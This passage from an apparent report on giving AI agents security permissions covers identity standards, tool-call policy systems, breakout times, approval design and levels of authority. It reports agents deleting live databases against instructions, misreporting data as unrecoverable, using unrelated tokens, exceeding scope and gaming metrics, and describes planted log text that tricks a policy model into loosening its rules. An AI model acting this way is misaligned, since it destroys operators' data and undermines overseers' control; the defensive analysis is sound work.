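| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Removes an agent the company no longer uses |

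MCP connectors already use OAuth to authorise agents, but an organisation can still issue tokens that grant far too much access. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned in its comments to NIST of a mismatch between the detailed controls people expect for agents and those organisations have put in place.

In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how such standards could work for agents. One possible use case is security agents that recommend or take action, which they consider a higher risk because security data is sensitive. The project would initially cover agents inside an organisation but not outside agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

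The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, it published ten principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Biometric Update explains that the principles include making an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and keeping what it is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try. NIST considers several controls necessary to stop a confused deputy, including limits on delegation and access decisions that follow fixed rules. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

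NIST plans to publish a practice guide with working examples, but in mid-November 2026 its cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) still listed the project, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, as soliciting comments. A company that wants to deploy an agent now will have to test its own combination of standards.

### Progent and limits on tool calls

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Its rules can allow or forbid a tool depending on the details of the call, and specify what happens when the system blocks a call. For the invoice investigation, a rule might allow log searches and isolation only for workstation 114.

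The system can start with general rules and have a language model add rules specific to the user's request. After a tool call, the model can decide whether the result justifies changing the rules, which gives the agent some freedom to follow unexpected leads. For example, if the logs showed that the thief had moved to workstation 203, the model could extend the agent's permissions to that machine.

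But an attacker could exploit this flexibility by planting a false log entry about workstation 203. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results may lead Progent to relax its restrictions. The company could avoid this by letting the model tighten the rules but not loosen them without approval from the policy service, which would base its decision on records the attacker can't edit.

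Progent's firm guarantees also depend on people writing correct and complete rules. Its tools can check rules for errors in form and overlapping conditions, but a well-formed rule can still give an agent too much power. Progent controls only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from writing a false summary or wrongly advising an analyst to dismiss an alert.

A company testing such a system should measure how many legitimate actions the system blocks as well as how many attacks it stops. If the system wrongly refused 2% of the example company's 200 necessary isolations a year, four compromised workstations a year would stay connected until a person intervened. The test should also include attackers who know the rules and can plant text in the logs to get the model to change those rules.

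## Whether AI systems should hold administrative roles

The example company's agent can only request permission from a policy service to isolate a workstation. The company could instead make it a domain administrator, able to disable accounts, reset passwords and change security settings without requesting permission.

The case for giving AI systems administrative roles rests on four premises: intrusions spread faster than people can approve a response, containing them requires high permissions, human administrators also make mistakes and can be deceived, and existing security software already has this much power. Each premise is at least partly true, but together they support fast containment more strongly than they support giving a language model an administrative role.

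### How fast intrusions spread

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminal intrusions in 2025 had an average breakout time of 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The company's average was 1 hour 58 minutes in its 2018 report and 48 minutes in its 2025 report (Columbus, *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, 2026). The security company ReliaQuest found an average of 34 minutes among its own customers, and a fastest time of four minutes (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*, 2026).

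If an intrusion takes the average 29 minutes to spread, a person already on duty has time to respond. If the night-shift analyst takes ten minutes to read the evidence and approve an isolation, 19 minutes remain. Nobody could do that in the record time of 27 seconds. The company needs to know what share of intrusions spread within ten minutes, which the average and the record don't show.

Attackers who use AI agents may leave defenders less time to respond. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that a person at a keyboard issues dozens of commands an hour, while an AI agent issues about 1,500. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked it, and took five scrambled passwords from the domain controller 17 minutes later. In July 2026, another agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in under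 13 minutes.

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said in September that "breakout time is over". The company is moving away from the measure but hasn't agreed on a replacement, so its 2025 average is still the latest figure.

Some attacks by agents are much slower. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out in ten hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026), the company estimated that people would have needed about two weeks. Ten hours is still plenty of time for someone to approve a response.

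Breakout time also does not measure thefts that need only one account. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. In 27 confirmed cases of password-stealing malware, attackers signed in with the stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026). In such cases, ending sessions quickly matters more than isolating machines.

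Responses to intrusions are often late because nobody has noticed the intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time an intruder spent in a network before discovery rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and was 122 days for espionage. A ten-minute wait for human approval makes little difference to an intrusion that has gone unnoticed for two weeks.

Even after someone notices an attack, approval may be a small part of the delay. In September 2026, AI agents carried out most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit. Columbus reports that the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to begin its response and needed another nine to contain the attack. The volunteers had to assemble in person and write a containment plan. A fixed rule, or a person on call with authority to disconnect the affected server,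 might have saved most of those hours.

### The argument for wider autonomy

Security vendors have argued most forcefully that defenders need AI to respond quickly enough to attacks. Mike McPherson, a senior vice president at ReliaQuest, claims in the company's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* that defenders using AI agents contain threats in four minutes on average. He calls containment "a race that manual response, at 16 hours on average without automation, cannot win". CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* describes an attacker whose AI agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. It warns that defenders "relying on human-speed responses in this new AI era will find themselves outpaced".

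Both companies sell automated defence, but that doesn't make their advice wrong. If manual response takes 16 hours, a company that insists on it will fail to stop most attackers. After AI agents completed an attack in less than an hour, Security Magazine quoted similar advice that defenders need "lower friction in their response mechanisms".

ReliaQuest's figures would be more convincing if the two groups of incidents were alike, because easy cases are quicker to contain whoever handles them. The comparison also supports automation in general, including playbooks with fixed rules. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting service uses AI to sort more than 14 million leads a day, but still relies on expert hunters to make decisions about what the AI finds. The service sends customers only about 36,000 notifications a year.

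### Whether containment needs high permissions

Some responses to attacks need administrative permissions. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups in 2025 attacked backups, account systems and the software that runs virtual machines. Some attackers used badly configured certificate settings to create administrator accounts that got around regular password changes. Only someone with high-level permissions can remove such an account.

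The response tool can hold those permissions instead of the language model, as it did when the agent asked to isolate workstation 114. The policy service's check can take less than a second, so withholding the permissions from the model adds almost no delay.

Using a policy service is less flexible than giving the AI system an administrative role, because the service blocks any action its rules don't cover, even when that action is the right response to a new kind of attack. An administrative role would help most in those cases, but figures on breakout time don't show how common they are.

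Kutscher recommends the strictest access limits for virtualisation and management platforms, because an attacker who controls them can disable many systems at once. An AI agent with an administrative role would give attackers another way in.

### Mistakes by human administrators

Attackers often get past people by phoning them. According to Kutscher, attackers got in through phone calls in 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and only software flaws were a more common way in. Some groups call IT help desks and persuade staff to bypass the second step of a sign-in. CrowdStrike's threat hunters detected twice as many intrusions of this kind in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months.

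An agent has some advantages here because it doesn't get tired and can apply the same identity check at any hour. But false claims of authority, a written version of the same trick, often worked in Pandey and Bhujang's test.

A caller who deceives one help-desk worker has to start again with the next, but text that hijacks one AI agent may work at every company that uses the same model in a similar way. An attacker can send it to all of them in one afternoon.

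To choose between a person and an agent, the company would need to compare them on the same task. In a small test by Nyberg and colleagues, people did much better than the trained defenders, but those defenders weren't language models. The result is a reason to run a better comparison before replacing human administrators.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Companies already give security software extensive control over their computers. CrowdStrike's Falcon, for example, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine.

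On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon security software. According to the company's root cause analysis, the update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when the software had supplied only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

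The CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker and no AI agent. A checking program should have caught the fault but had a bug of its own, and the update went to customers without a staged release. The company has since begun releasing such updates in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

Most customers kept using privileged security software afterwards, which supports the view that such access can be worth the risk. But that precedent only covers software whose maker can test each update before releasing it. An AI agent's next action depends on text it hasn't read yet, some of which an attacker may have written, so a staged release can't test the agent against that text in advance.

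### Agents that damaged live systems

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which makes software development tools. According to his public posts, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent's messages stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

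The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon cost-tracking service had gone down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes. The agent had reportedly chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and argued that a person or any other tool could have caused the same outage. It then required a second person's review for access to live systems.

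In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had run into a credential problem during a routine task and used an access token it found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it also allowed deletion.

These cases became public because they were dramatic, so they can't show how often agents cause such damage. They also involved coding agents rather than agents defending a network. But in each case, the agent could delete live data when its task didn't require it. Amazon's defence therefore supports narrower permissions, whether or not Kiro chose badly.

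AI laboratories' own agents also acted outside their authorised scope in 2026. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* warns that an agent with permission to test one company may also attack that company's suppliers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

An agent can also exceed its authority by pursuing a goal too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an agent that is supposed to keep a system running, so it disables security updates to avoid restarts. If the example company judged its agent by the number of open alerts, the agent could improve its results by switching off a noisy sensor. The agent couldn't do this without permission to change security settings.

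### Hijacked agents and unclear responsibility

An agent that reads attackers' text can follow instructions in it, and no published defence reliably prevents this. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers put malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

An attacker who already controls a machine can use the AI agent installed on it. Help Net Security describes one intruder who used Claude Code to prepare tools and open a concealed connection to an outside server. On another computer, commands that were run through the ChatGPT desktop application read an internal document and then the user's saved passwords. Mike Nichols of the security company Elastic warns that when an attacker is behind an agent, "its activity looks exactly like the employee who installed it". If the agent's normal work includes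 resetting passwords and changing firewall rules, an attacker could do both without looking unusual.

It can also be hard to establish who was responsible for a mistake. The six agencies describe a group of AI agents that approve payments together. One plans, another looks up information and a third acts, so investigators may struggle to find which decision caused the mistake. Repeating the request may not reproduce the mistake.

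Priyesh Bansal told SC Media that companies should distinguish between what a person did directly, what an agent did for a person, and what an agent did alone within preapproved limits. An agent that can act only through recorded tool calls may leave a fuller record than a person typing commands, though the record is much better evidence of what the agent did than of why. Someone in the company also has to answer for the decision to give the agent the power to act, and the agencies recommend deciding who in advance.

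### The six agencies' verdict

The agencies, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published their guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give it "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems".

An administrative role at the example company would give an AI broad access to critical systems, which this advice rules out. Read strictly, the advice rules out much more, including an AI analyst that only reads security logs, because those logs are sensitive. It also rules out most containment, which is seldom low-risk because a mistake or a delay can do serious damage.

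Other parts of the guidance support a looser reading. The agencies recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and human approval before an agent carries them out. This advice would have little purpose if agents could never take part in such actions. The agencies also ask organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

By that test, the example company might classify isolating one ordinary workstation as low-risk, since a mistake costs about $200 and staff can quickly release the machine. Isolating the account server would remain high-risk. The guidance mainly covers agents built on language models, so the company could still use a fixed playbook for urgent containment.

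The agencies want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature. This is sound advice for an agent that books meetings, where a delay does little harm. In network defence, a delay can let an intrusion spread. The guidance does not explain how to weigh that harm against the harm an agent might do. However, the company can estimate both for each action, as it did when setting thresholds for automated response.

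### Errors at 5,000 actions a day

If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and one in every 10,000 is a harmful error, it will make a harmful error every two days on average.

Now suppose that 1% of the actions, or 50 a day, are irreversible, such as permanently deleting a file. If errors fall evenly across all actions, 1% of the harmful errors will be irreversible too:

5,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.005 a day

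That is one every 200 days. The company could have a person approve all 50 irreversible actions each day and let the agent do the rest alone. This seems worthwhile, since people would review only 1% of the agent's actions.

The error rate in this example is optimistically low. At 99% precision, the minimum Microsoft reports for its automatic containment, the agent would make 50 harmful errors a day and an irreversible one every two days.

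The assumption that errors fall evenly also fails under attack. The rate of one in 10,000 comes from ordinary work, where nobody chooses which mistakes happen, but an attacker will aim for the most damaging action. If an attacker plants text in ten alerts a day, and each has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible action, the company should expect one such action every ten days without human approval, even though the agent's performance on ordinary alerts hasn't changed.

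The attacker may also look for irreversible actions that the company has labelled reversible. Disabling an account is easy to undo unless it belongs to the only remaining administrator who could re-enable it. Pausing a backup normally does no lasting harm, but it can make data unrecoverable if ransomware strikes an hour later. The company therefore has to consider sequences of actions as well as single ones.

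### When approval becomes routine

If a reviewer receives 50 approval requests a day and one harmful request arrives every 200 days, only one request in 10,000 should be refused. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.99% of the time. Careful review, at three minutes per request, would take two and a half hours a day, and the reviewer would almost never find anything wrong.

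Most people reviewing an AI system's requests would start to skim them. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, an irreversible error gets through every 2,000 days. If routine lowers the catch rate to 20%, one gets through every 250 days, compared with every 200 days with no reviewer. At either catch rate, the errors that get through would be logged as approved by a human.

The company can measure this by adding harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should refuse. Two a week would give about 100 results a year. The policy service would have to block these requests even if the reviewer approved them.

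Requiring fewer approvals would also help. For example, the agent could move suspicious files to a locked folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. If this made half of the irreversible actions reversible, the reviewer would get 25 requests a day and have more time for each.

The reviewer should also see the original evidence alongside the agent's summary. The agencies add that system designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt its own actions.

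Human approval works only if someone is available to give it. Hubbard suggests that a security operations centre ask whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. A company that can't answer yes needs some automatic containment, or it will have none for much of the week.

### Five levels of authority

The company can give an AI system more authority than a chatbot has without making it a domain administrator. Bansal grades an agent's risk by what it can do, what data it can access and how widely it connects to other systems. The agencies recommend increasing autonomy in stages and withdrawing it after failures. The table shows five possible levels.

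| Level | What the agent may do | What a hijacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Search logs and recommend actions | Hide an attack or mislead staff |
| Reversible actions | Isolate ordinary workstations, end sessions | Cause temporary outages |
| Emergency powers that expire | Take stronger actions for a short time after a set trigger | Cause a large outage during a real or faked emergency |
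| Two-party approval | Propose high-impact actions for two people to approve | Cause serious damage if both people approve |
| Full administration | Change accounts, settings and machines without approval | Take over or disable the network |

Read-only access still carries risk, because the agent may wrongly dismiss an alert or reveal what is in the logs. To justify this access, the company should use its own closed cases to test the agent, including cases with planted text, and check a random sample of the alerts the agent dismisses. It should also confirm that the agent can't send log data to an outside address.

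Before letting an agent take reversible actions, the company needs evidence that it contains attacks better than a fixed playbook does. The company could record what each would have done over several months, then compare the missed attacks, the false containments and the cost of these errors. Testers should also try to make the agent cause outages. Staff need to practise reversing the agent's actions and time how long it takes, since reconnecting a workstation doesn't recover orders lost while it was offline.

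**Emergency powers** suit attacks that spread while nobody is available. The policy service might let the agent disable unprotected accounts for 30 minutes if three workstations show signs of ransomware and no person responds within five minutes. Fixed software has to decide whether an emergency exists, because a hijacked agent could declare a false one. The company would need to run exercises at night and at weekends to learn how quickly people respond, how often the trigger goes off by mistake and whether an attacker can set it off.

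**Two-party approval** allows stronger actions than emergency powers do, but the actions can happen only as fast as people approve them. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of harmful requests, both will miss 4%, but the pair will still miss 20% if the second reviewer just trusts the first. Test requests can show which figure is closer to the actual rate. The company should also measure how long approval takes at different hours, and keep a faster way to isolate an ordinary workstation.

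Full administration requires far more evidence than the other levels. If the true rate of harmful errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so the company would need about 30,000 actions without a harmful error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

At 5,000 actions a day, that takes six days. But most of those actions would be routine, and a good record on log searches is weak evidence that the agent can delete accounts safely. If the agent took 50 irreversible actions a day, the company would need 600 days without a harmful error. It could test more quickly on a copy of its network, provided the copy was realistic. The company would have to start again whenever it changed the model. The result would also apply only to ordinary conditions, so the company would need separate tests in which skilled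 attackers kept adapting their planted text to the agent.

The company would also have to show that it could stop the agent. Columbus suggests measuring how quickly security teams can shut down their own agents. An agent working at 1,500 commands an hour could issue 250 in the ten minutes it might take someone to notice a problem and withdraw its access. If the agent administers the account directory, a hijacker could use some of those commands to disable the accounts of the people trying to stop it. The company therefore needs a way to cut the agent off that doesn't depend on anything the agent can change, and should prove that it works before giving the agent more than read-only access.
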